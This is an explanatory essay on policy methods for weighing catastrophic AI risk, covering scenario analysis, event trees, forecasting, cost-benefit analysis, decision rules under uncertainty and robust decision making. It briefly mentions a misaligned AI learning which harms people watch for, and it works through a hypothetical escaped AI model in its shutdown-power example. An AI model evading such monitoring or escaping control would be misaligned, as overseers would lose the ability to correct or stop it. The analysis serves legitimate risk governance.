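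But the insurers estimate only the losses from the Atlanta bomb, not its likelihood, and for AI the likelihood is more disputed than the losses. It is also unclear which event underwriters would assign a probability to. A bomb at that exact corner and minute has almost no chance of happening, so they would have to decide whether the scenario stands for any radioactive bomb in Atlanta or for one in any American city. If they read scenarios broadly, two of them may cover some of the same attacks, and adding up their losses would count those attacks twice.

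In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (August 2026), Carpenter proposed that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It would probably work best for risks like a cyberattack on hospitals, for which insurers have policies and past claims to consult. They have nothing comparable for a faction seizing power with AI, and most of the harm would be uninsured.

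Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Real disasters may come in clusters, for instance when many attackers exploit a newly discovered weakness, and the simple Poisson model leaves that out. Published accounts could give ideas to criminals, or show a misaligned AI system which harmful actions people were watching for. Some of the work might have to stay secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to catch mistakes.

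### Tracing the steps from hazard to harm

An underwriter can give one figure for a whole catastrophe without showing where it came from, but safety engineers usually split the event into steps. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to do the same by mapping each route from a hazard to a harm and estimating its likelihood and severity. An event tree, one standard tool, starts with an initial event and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back through the failures that could combine to cause it.

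The underwriters' figure for blackouts could come from an event tree. Suppose 20 groups a year try to attack a power grid using AI. If 10% of them develop a working attack, 5% of those attacks get past the grid's defences, and 20% of the successful intrusions cause a large blackout, the expected number of large blackouts is 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.02 a year. Officials can use the tree to estimate a policy's effect. For example, better defences that halved the 5% would also halve the expected number of blackouts.

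The steps may depend on one another, though. A stronger AI model might raise the share of groups with a working attack from 10% to 20% and also help them evade the defences, raising that probability from 5% to 15%. The expected number of blackouts would then increase sixfold, to 0.12 a year. An analyst who updated only the first step would calculate only a twofold increase. Touzet and colleagues recommend tools such as Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each step depends on the others.

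They also criticise AI companies for publishing little beyond measurements of what their models can do, which are only one input to a risk estimate.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because they only partly understand the inner workings of the systems they train. Their probability estimates are also less reliable. Nuclear engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, but several numbers in an AI event tree, which splits a catastrophe into steps, would be guesses. Splitting it up is still useful, because two experts who disagree about the total probability can find out which step they disagree about.

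### Do officials use the results?

Nobody has yet shown that any of these combined methods improved a government's decision. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend adding forecasts to the scenario planning that intelligence analysts already do, but they did not test this. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether dark speculation is useless would be to try it.

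There is better evidence on forecasts alone, and it is discouraging because analysts rarely used even accurate ones. From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market, where staff traded contracts whose prices reflected the chance of events such as a North Korean nuclear test. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) found that analysts cited the market in only about two finished reports a year. A separate project, which collected probabilities directly and identified the first superforecasters, was even more accurate, but none of the people interviewed for the paper knew of any attempt to use its forecasts in a finished report.

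No agency ran the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a time, then returned it to the research agency that had helped create it. That agency's leaders decided that running a working system was outside their remit, and the funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why so little came of all this:

| Barrier | Share of interviewees |
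|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as a lack of career incentives to use the forecasts | 60% |
| Little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| Not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use or lack of transparency | 8% |

These shares are rough. They come mainly from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting programmes last, so some interviewees may have been suggesting remedies rather than explaining what went wrong. All the interviewees also knew the platforms already, unlike most intelligence staff.

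Officials might take more interest in forecasts if they were combined with scenarios. If a forecast gives Vladimir Putin a 10% chance of leaving power, a scenario can describe what his departure would mean, which the forecast leaves out. But combining the two wouldn't change anyone's career incentives. Scenario planning has had similar problems, and Fitzsimmons describes how the Pentagon's bureaucracy undermines its own scenario work.

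RAND's experience also suggests that a forecasting programme can close even if its methods are good. In May 2025, RAND said it wanted its programme to become the world's leading source of crowd forecasts on policy questions (RAND, 2025). By August 2026 the programme had closed, although it had only recently produced integrated strategic forecasting. RAND has kept an archive of 298 scored questions and the forecasters' rankings. These records can show who was accurate, but not whether a forecast ever changed an official's decision.

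Dan Spokojny, a former American diplomat, doubts that publishing good forecasts will change officials' minds, since officials can pick the ones that suit them. Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, describes three ways for forecasters to work more closely with policymakers. They could run early-warning systems for particular dangers, estimate how well each proposed policy would work, or supply a probability for every factual claim behind a decision. Spokojny considers the last unworkable for now and admits that nobody knows which arrangement is best.

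Estimating how well each policy would work looks the most promising for AI, because forecasters would be informing a decision that officials already have to make. If ministers are considering an identity check for people who rent AI chips, forecasters could estimate the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack with and without the check. Only one of those forecasts could be scored, since the government will either introduce the check or not. And if officials tend to act when the danger is already growing, attacks may be more common where the check is introduced, even if it works. Forecasters would therefore have to be told to assume that everything else is the same in both cases.

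A government could test the combination of forecasts and scenarios without waiting for a catastrophe. It could give some planning teams scenarios with estimated probabilities, along with regularly updated forecasts, and give similar teams the usual briefings. Reviewers could then judge the plans without knowing which materials each team had received. They could check whether a plan had an obvious gap, such as no agency with the power to order a shutdown, but they couldn't tell whether its probabilities of catastrophe were right.

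## How much is it worth paying to avert an unlikely catastrophe?

Even a government that trusts its forecasts has to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster that will probably never happen. Economists usually approach this with cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a programme with the expected loss it would prevent. If a disaster would cause a loss *L*, and a programme lowers its probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the programme is worth its cost *C* when

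(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*.

Dividing the cost of a policy by the loss a catastrophe would cause gives the break-even reduction, the smallest cut in the catastrophe's probability that would justify the spending. But most of the harm in the worst AI catastrophes would be deaths, so a government can't do this calculation without putting a dollar value on them.

### The value of a statistical life

American agencies look at how much people will pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million. Economists would call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. They estimate the real figure from surveys and from people's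 choices, such as buying smoke detectors or taking dangerous jobs for higher wages. The figure doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for prices and incomes. The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million, according to Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026).

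At $14.2 million per life, the loss if all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States died would be about $4.8 quadrillion. A $10 billion programme, which would cost each American about $29, would break even if it cut the chance of this by 2.1 in a million. The break-even reduction is 4.5 in a million using the health department's low value for a life, and 1.4 in a million using its high value.

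However, multiplying the value of one statistical life by a whole population is questionable. The $4.8 quadrillion is more than 160 times what the country produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. Paying $29 to avoid a 2-in-a-million risk resembles the choices economists have studied, but the same method values a one-percentage-point cut in risk at $142,000 per person, well over a year's output per head. People who had already given up much of their income would pay less for each further reduction. The EPA notes that its rules typically lower a person's risk by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, and the official values are meant for changes of about that size.

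The method can also make the loss look too small. People in wage studies are weighing the risk of their own deaths, which their children and their country would survive. Adding up 340 million such choices leaves out whatever else would be lost if everyone died at once, as well as the deaths of people in other countries.

American agencies don't always put a dollar value on lives, either. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises the EPA for leaving such values out of its analysis of air pollution rules.

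### Why the reduction matters more than the total risk

In cost-benefit analysis, a programme's value depends on how much it lowers the risk, so even a very high risk doesn't justify a programme that would do nothing about it. Cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9998% is worth as much as cutting it from 0.001% to 0.0008%, because both lower it by 2 in a million.

The total risk still matters because it limits how much a programme can remove. If the sceptics in the 2023 study are right and the risk is 0.12%, the $10 billion programme would have to remove about 1/580 of that risk to break even. If the concerned group's 20% is right, it would have to remove only about 1/97,000. Views on whether the programme would break even also depend on its design, since even a sceptic might think a well-designed one could remove 1/580 of the risk, and a worried expert might think a badly designed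 one would achieve nothing.

A programme could also backfire. Suppose some safety research has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 5 in a million, and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount because it helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. On average it lowers the risk by 1 in a million, which is too little to justify spending $10 billion.

### What ordinary methods recommend

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States spends far too little to prevent catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk of one from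 these three sources at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% in the next decade.

Shulman and Thornley then assume that the package would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. Since at least five-ninths of the world's people would die in such a catastrophe, this would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, near the bottom of the official range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted by 7% a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion, well above the cost. With a less cautious value of life, a 3% discount rate and their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are about 20 times the cost.

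The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many possible versions of the next decade and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is plausible if the total risk is 1.85%, because the package would need to remove only about a twentieth of it. Someone who put the total at 0.05% couldn't accept the figure, because the package would have to remove more risk than they think exists.

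Most of the money is for pandemic measures, which can be justified without estimating the risk of unprecedented disasters. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has come roughly once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion of the package for AI. On their most cautious assumptions, this part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 15 in a million. This threshold is higher than the earlier 2 in a million because they use a lower value of life, assume that some people survive and discount the benefit. They have a good case for spending billions on AI safety, but they don't show that hundreds of billions would be worthwhile.

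### How much should a country spend?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a much larger figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high.

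In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, and each further dollar would do less than the last. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and ignores future generations. The table shows how the recommended spending changes when one assumption changes.

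| Assumption | Recommended spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk is 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

If the risk is only 0.1%, the recommended spending falls to zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1% in 65% of them.

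These percentages seem too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Jones calculates that removing the whole 1% risk would be worth about 1.2 years' GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' GDP but lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. That reduction is worth about 0.4 years' GDP, a quarter of what it costs. The mismatch appears to come from the units, because the model measures spending in ten-year blocks but the value of life in single years. With consistent units, the main case would justify no spending, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded about 2.4%.

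That doesn't mean governments should spend nothing, because the result follows from Jones's guess that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the total risk. On that guess, the first $10 billion would lower a 1% risk by about 1.2 in a million, a little less than the break-even figure. If it lowered the risk ten times as much, because researchers began with the cheapest and most useful measures, it would easily be worth the money. The answer depends on how well early spending works, which nobody has measured. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones doesn't claim to know exactly what the right number is.

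*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even with a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. This is an estimate of the most society should give up to eliminate the risk entirely, so a programme that removed only part of the risk would justify a smaller sacrifice.

### Trading growth against extinction

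Besides spending money, a government could lower the risk by slowing AI development, but it would give up some of the benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how high a risk of extinction people should accept in return for those benefits.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they already are. If γ is 2 or more, extra income can't raise wellbeing past a fixed limit.

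Jones compares a world without advanced AI, where consumption grows by 2% a year, with one where AI brings faster growth but might kill everyone as soon as people start using it. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve | AI brings unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
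| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The middle row, where γ is 2, shows how the ceiling on wellbeing works. Jones sets death at 0 and an average American's life today at 6, because people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in it. The ceiling is then 7, so even unlimited consumption would raise wellbeing by only one point, while extinction would remove all six. If incomes would otherwise stay as they are, the gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below 1 in 7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the extra point anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

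Medical progress changes the result because this ceiling doesn't apply to the value of a longer life. If AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, people could rationally accept a risk of more than 25% even when γ is 3. This is probably the best argument for accepting some danger, but it assumes that safer or slower research couldn't deliver the same cures. Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer.

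Small changes in the risk matter too. In a simpler version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year people use it. If γ is 1 and each year brings a 1% risk of extinction, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but expose them to a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start. Houlden extends *The AI Dilemma* to include the possibility of growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

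People can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do. Someone poor has more to gain from higher consumption than someone rich, so they may reasonably accept a larger risk to get it. But a catastrophe would kill both of them, regardless of whose preference the government followed.

### When the expected loss has no limit

All these calculations assume that the expected loss is a finite number. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes it isn't, a result known as the "dismal theorem".

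Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI disaster costs more than $10 billion, a 1% chance that it costs more than $100 billion, and so on, with the chance falling tenfold each time the cost rises tenfold. Disasters costing between $10 billion and $100 billion then have a 9% chance, so they add at least $0.9 billion to the expected loss. Those costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion have a 0.9% chance and also add at least $0.9 billion. Every further tenfold range adds at least the same amount, so the expected loss is infinite if losses have no upper limit. If the chance instead fell a hundredfold each time, the expected loss would be finite.

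Weitzman (2009) argued in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change* that ignorance can produce such a thick tail. Because scientists have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes might vary, they have to give extreme outcomes more weight than a bell curve would. The theorem also assumes that the harm from losing another dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. If the tail is thick enough and this harm grows fast enough, the expected loss is infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't be used to decide how much to spend.

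In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many realistic cases don't meet. The expected loss is finite if the distribution has a thinner tail or if there is a limit to how bad the worst outcome can be. People's behaviour suggests that there is such a limit, at least for their own deaths. Drivers accept a small risk of dying to get somewhere sooner, which would make no sense if death were infinitely bad.

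The $4.8 quadrillion calculated earlier can serve as a rough limit on the loss to Americans alive today. In the example above, disasters costing more than $10 billion add about $5.6 billion to the expected loss if the limit is $1 trillion, and about $14 billion if it is $4.8 quadrillion. The second figure is two and a half times the first only because the analyst allowed for worse disasters. With a thicker tail, the difference would be greater. Officials who receive an estimate of expected loss should therefore ask what worst outcome the analyst allowed for.

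### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The maximum worth paying rises enormously if a government also counts everyone who might live in the future. Critics of planning for AI catastrophe object that, by this reasoning, a tiny probability of vast harm could justify almost anything.

Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save 100 trillion lives in return. If you think there is a one in a trillion chance that this is true, handing over the wallet saves 100 lives on average. If you are more doubtful, the stranger can promise to save more people. Philosophers call a way of making decisions "fanatical" if a large enough prize always outweighs a guaranteed benefit,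 however unlikely the prize is.

A common argument for preventing extinction is that losing all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. Shulman and Thornley think the problem with this argument is that it implies governments should accept extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in the risk. Voters would reject a government that followed it, since that government might pay researchers not to develop slightly dangerous technologies, build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to fund all this.

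One way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Jones's ceiling on wellbeing does this for good outcomes. When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the model favours accepting any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. But a planner already close to a limit would see little difference between a disaster that killed 8 billion people and one that killed 80 billion.

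Another approach is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. The result depends on how you divide up the risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster over a century is about 1 in 36 million on any given day. A government that considered each day separately would never act, although it would if it considered the whole century.

You could instead become more sceptical as the promised stakes grow. This works well against the mugger, who can easily make up any number of lives. But it works every time only if your confidence falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, and the real probabilities may not fall that fast. Someone who followed this rule strictly could dismiss good evidence of a real danger just because it threatened a great many people.

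Some philosophers accept fanaticism because the alternatives also lead to strange results. Suppose you would always swap a chance of saving some number of people for a 1% smaller chance of saving a thousand times as many. Each swap looks sensible, but after 1,000 of them you have given up near-certainty for a chance of about 1 in 23,000. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the swaps, and it is hard to explain why that one is worse than the one before. But a government that accepted fanaticism would have no grounds for refusing demands from anyone who could describe a large enough disaster, however unlikely.

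Shulman and Thornley propose that governments spend what today's citizens are willing to pay for their own safety, plus whatever they choose to give for the sake of future people. This keeps the costs acceptable to voters, but it gives future generations only as much protection as voters want for them. Shulman and Thornley think this matters little in practice, because the measures that protect people alive today would remove most of the risk that governments could remove.

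### Do ordinary AI estimates have this problem?

Estimates between 0.1% and 10% are far too high for Pascal's mugging to be a fair comparison. An American's chance of dying in a car accident over ten years is about 0.1%, and nobody thinks wearing a seat belt is fanatical. The sums above also count only people alive today, so the number at risk isn't invented.

A single programme can have a much smaller effect, such as the reduction of 2 in a million that would justify $10 billion. Regulators do handle risks that small, and the EPA has proposed a unit called a "micro-risk" for a one in a million chance of dying. But an air pollution rule that lowers every American's risk of dying by 2 in a million will fairly reliably save about 700 people. A programme that lowers the chance of extinction by the same amount also saves about 700 Americans on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody.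 Cost-benefit analysis treats the two as equally good. Jones observes that many people don't think a 10% chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and that this instinct could justify more caution about extinction.

The comparison to Pascal's mugging is fairer when someone claims a tiny reduction in risk that nobody can check. No experiment could distinguish a programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 2 in a million from one that does nothing, so supporters of any programme can claim that it achieves this reduction.

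Officials can make such claims easier to check by asking where the reduction comes from. Suppose the total risk is 1%, a fifth of it comes from engineered pathogens, and better screening of DNA orders would stop 1% of those attacks. Screening would then reduce the total risk by 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 20 in a million, which would justify spending up to about $97 billion. If the total risk is 0.1%, the reduction is 2 in a million and a $10 billion programme would roughly break even. The government still can't verify the total risk, but it can test the screening by placing fake orders and counting how many get through.

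The total risk matters more for expensive policies. To be worth the money, a policy that cost Americans $1 trillion would have to lower the chance of everyone in the country dying by about 0.02 percentage points. That is 1/500 of a 10% risk but a fifth of a 0.1% risk.

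## How can a policy be chosen when the probability is disputed?

Officials often have to choose a policy while experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Some decision rules require no probability, and others require only a rough estimate. But two governments that agree on all the facts can choose opposite policies if they use different rules.

### Three rules and one table

Suppose a government could do nothing about advanced AI, build response capacity (such as emergency teams, monitoring and a legal power to order shutdowns), or put strict limits on AI development. The table gives invented figures for the total loss under each policy, in billions of dollars, depending on whether AI is on course to cause a catastrophe.

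| Policy | Loss if no catastrophe is coming | Loss if a catastrophe is coming | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 |
| Build response capacity | 5 | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Strict limits | 250 | 150 | 250 | 250 |

Strict limits lead to a loss of 250 if AI is safe, because the country gives up much of AI's benefit. The loss is smaller if AI is dangerous, even counting the damage the limits fail to prevent, because a dangerous technology would have brought fewer benefits.

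A cautious government might compare only the worst loss under each policy and choose the policy with the smallest. Economists call this the minimax rule, or "maximin" when they count gains instead of losses. The worst losses are 1,000, 300 and 250, so the government would choose strict limits.

Another government might want to avoid a choice it would greatly regret. A policy's regret is the difference between its loss in a given future and the loss under the best policy for that future. If no catastrophe is coming, doing nothing is best, and the regrets are 0 for doing nothing, 5 for response capacity and 250 for strict limits. If one is coming, strict limits are best, with a loss of 150, and the regrets are 850, 150 and 0, in the same order. Response capacity has the smallest maximum regret, 150, so this government would build it.

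A third government might minimise expected loss. If *p* is the chance that a catastrophe is coming, the expected losses are:

- do nothing: 1,000*p*
- build response capacity: 5(1 − *p*) + 300*p* = 5 + 295*p*
- strict limits: 250(1 − *p*) + 150*p* = 250 − 100*p*

Building capacity beats doing nothing when 5 + 295*p* is less than 1,000*p*, which means *p* is above 5/705, or about 0.7%. It beats strict limits when 5 + 295*p* is less than 250 − 100*p*, which means *p* is below 245/395, or about 62%. An official who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could therefore agree to build capacity without settling their dispute.

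The width of that range depends entirely on the invented losses. If capacity cost 50 instead of 5 when no catastrophe occurs, it would be the best choice only at probabilities between about 7% and 57%. If it still cost 5 but lowered the loss from a catastrophe only to 800, the range would be about 2% to 27%. Officials who want to avoid arguing about probabilities therefore have to estimate costs and benefits well, and those estimates are also open to dispute when the catastrophe is unprecedented.

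### Where the rules break down

The minimax rule compares policies only by their worst losses. Strict limits have a worst loss only 50 lower than capacity's, but they lose 245 more if AI is safe. If strict limits lost 310 instead of 250 when AI is safe, the cautious government would switch to capacity. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods for climate economics, finds that choosing by the worst outcome is often too conservative.

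Minimising regret has a stranger weakness, because adding an option that the government would never choose can change how it ranks the others. Suppose someone adds a total ban on AI to the list, with a loss of 600 if no catastrophe is coming and 20 if one is. The smallest possible loss in a catastrophe falls from 150 to 20, so the largest regret for capacity rises from 150 to 280. The largest regret for strict limits is still 250, so the government now prefers them to capacity. It would never choose the ban itself, which has a largest regret of 600. A lobbyist could change the decision just by getting an extreme proposal onto the list. This can't happen with expected loss, because adding an option doesn't change the expected losses of the others.

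Officials who know nothing about the probabilities might treat every future as equally likely. With two futures, catastrophe has a 50% chance, and capacity is the better policy. But suppose an analyst splits catastrophe into four futures (an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack, a loss of control and a seizure of power), each with the same losses as before. Equal weights now give catastrophe an 80% chance, and strict limits become the better policy, only because the analyst divided the futures differently.

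Climate researchers have combined probabilities with regret to choose a policy when models disagree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) starts with 100 model structures based on published research, which differ in how they link the climate and the economy. The researchers worked out a good policy for each structure, using probabilities for the uncertain numbers within it. They then tested how each policy would perform if a different structure were correct, and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, without having to say which structure was most likely. AI researchers could use the same method, but they don't have 100 published models of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

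### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry", guides many governments and treaties. Under its weak form, which governments endorsed in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious harm. The strong form, which a group of environmentalists set out in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, requires people who want to do something potentially harmful to prove that it is safe. An AI company would then have to show that a new model was safe before building it.

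The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong form gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but deny other patients drugs that would have saved them. A rule against any step that could cause serious harm would therefore forbid a government both to regulate and to refuse to regulate.

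Sunstein also gives the example of an American proposal to reduce arsenic in drinking water, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. Without the stricter standard, more than 100 people a year might die in the worst case, though the standard might save as few as six. But spending money can also lead to deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. By the most pessimistic estimate Sunstein cites, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the standard might kill nearly 30 people a year. Researchers dispute that link, but under the strong principle even a disputed risk is enough to count against the standard.

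Strict limits on AI could similarly delay medical research, weaken defences against cyberattacks or let a less careful country take the lead. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people focus on one danger and overlook others. During the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, for example, people took precautions such as extra driving, some of which probably put them in more danger.

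This objection is strongest when the risks on each side are about the same size. Supporters of strict AI rules can reply that human extinction is far worse than a delayed medicine. Sunstein allows for this reply, but anyone who makes it is comparing the size and likelihood of the risks, which the strong principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Avoiding the worst outcome under ignorance

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls trying to eliminate the worst cases a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive under certain conditions. He applies the idea to AI in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), which is about the uncertainty Frank Knight described, where the possible outcomes are known but can't be assigned probabilities.

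Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either receive $100 or are shot. With option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the probabilities, most people would take B. Gardiner, following John Rawls, argues that this is sensible when you have no reliable probabilities, you care little about what you give up (here, an extra $50), and the worst outcome of the other option is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, or you would have to guard against anything a person could imagine.

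Economists object that considering only the worst case implies infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes people know the probabilities, which they don't here. Other economists say that such ignorance doesn't exist, because people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, about cars and mysterious noises, but the dogs still face real uncertainty. Likewise, the break-even calculation can show what probability an official's decision implies, but not whether there is any evidence for that probability.

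The hardest condition to meet in practice is that you care little about what you give up. Few people would refuse to pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe, but real precautions usually cost far more. Sunstein therefore asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much a government would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million. A government that looked only at the worst case would ban it, which would be foolish.

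In the invented table, building capacity instead of doing nothing cuts the worst loss from 1,000 to 300 and adds only 5 to the loss if AI is safe, so it easily passes Sunstein's test. Moving on to strict limits cuts the worst loss by only another 50 and adds another 245 to the loss if AI is safe. A government following the minimax rule would adopt the strict limits, but one following Sunstein probably wouldn't.

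Sunstein also points out that a government may face many unknown dangers at once. If it spent heavily to eliminate one, it might have nothing left for a hazard that is very bad but not catastrophic and has a 90% chance of happening. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the possible catastrophe is real, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise. He accepts that governments may end up taking too many precautions as a result.

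Complete ignorance is rare, however. Sunstein suggests that officials can more often give a range, such as "above 1% but below 5%", and in the table, expected loss alone is enough to justify building capacity across that range. Estimates for AI vary much more. But disagreeing about a probability is different from having no estimates at all, so the case for considering only the worst outcome is weaker than the size of the disagreement suggests.

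Others apply the idea to AI more confidently. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson calls AI a prime case for choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Tokson answers Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the probabilities are too unreliable for policy with the fair point that governments already regulate pandemics and climate change without exact numbers.

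Tokson's argument partly undermines itself, though. Tokson maintains that experts can roughly estimate the chance of extinction by multiplying the chances of each step, such as building superhuman AI and failing to control it. If they can, officials aren't ignorant of the probabilities and have less reason to look only at the worst case. Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if its likely benefits were smaller than the loss of innovation, which the minimax rule wouldn't allow. The basic safety requirements that Tokson supports may well be worth having, but measures with such small downsides don't need an extreme rule to justify them.

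### Testing a policy against many futures

Officials can also put off the argument about probabilities and look for ways their plans could fail. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe a method for this in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. They developed the method, called Robust Decision Making, with others at RAND. The people involved first agree on their goals, the policies they could adopt and what they don't know. Analysts then run a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, usually on a computer, and look for what the failures have in common. The officials revise the policy to deal with those failures, weigh the extra cost and test the new version.

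For example, suppose a government proposes a power to order cloud companies in its own country to shut down an escaped AI model. It doesn't know whether copies of the model will be only at home or also abroad, whether anyone will notice the escape within a day or only after a month, and whether the developer will report it or hide it. These three uncertainties, with two possibilities each, give eight possible futures.

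The power works in only one of the eight futures, where all the copies are in the home country, someone notices quickly and the developer reports it. If the government also requires cloud companies to report suspicious activity, the policy no longer depends on the developer and works in two futures. An agreement with foreign governments raises this to four. In the other four, nobody notices for a month, so the next step is to speed up detection. Working in four of the eight futures doesn't mean the policy has a 50% chance of working, because the futures may not be equally likely.

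A water agency in southern California used the method on its plan to 2030, which had ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and found that in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than expected, counting the cost of water shortages. The plan did worst when rainfall dropped by at least a tenth, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected, all in the same future. Checking supplies every five years and correcting any shortfall would have cut the number of these high-cost futures to about 30. The agency chose to do this and to expand water recycling and storage for dry years, which lowered the number to 25.

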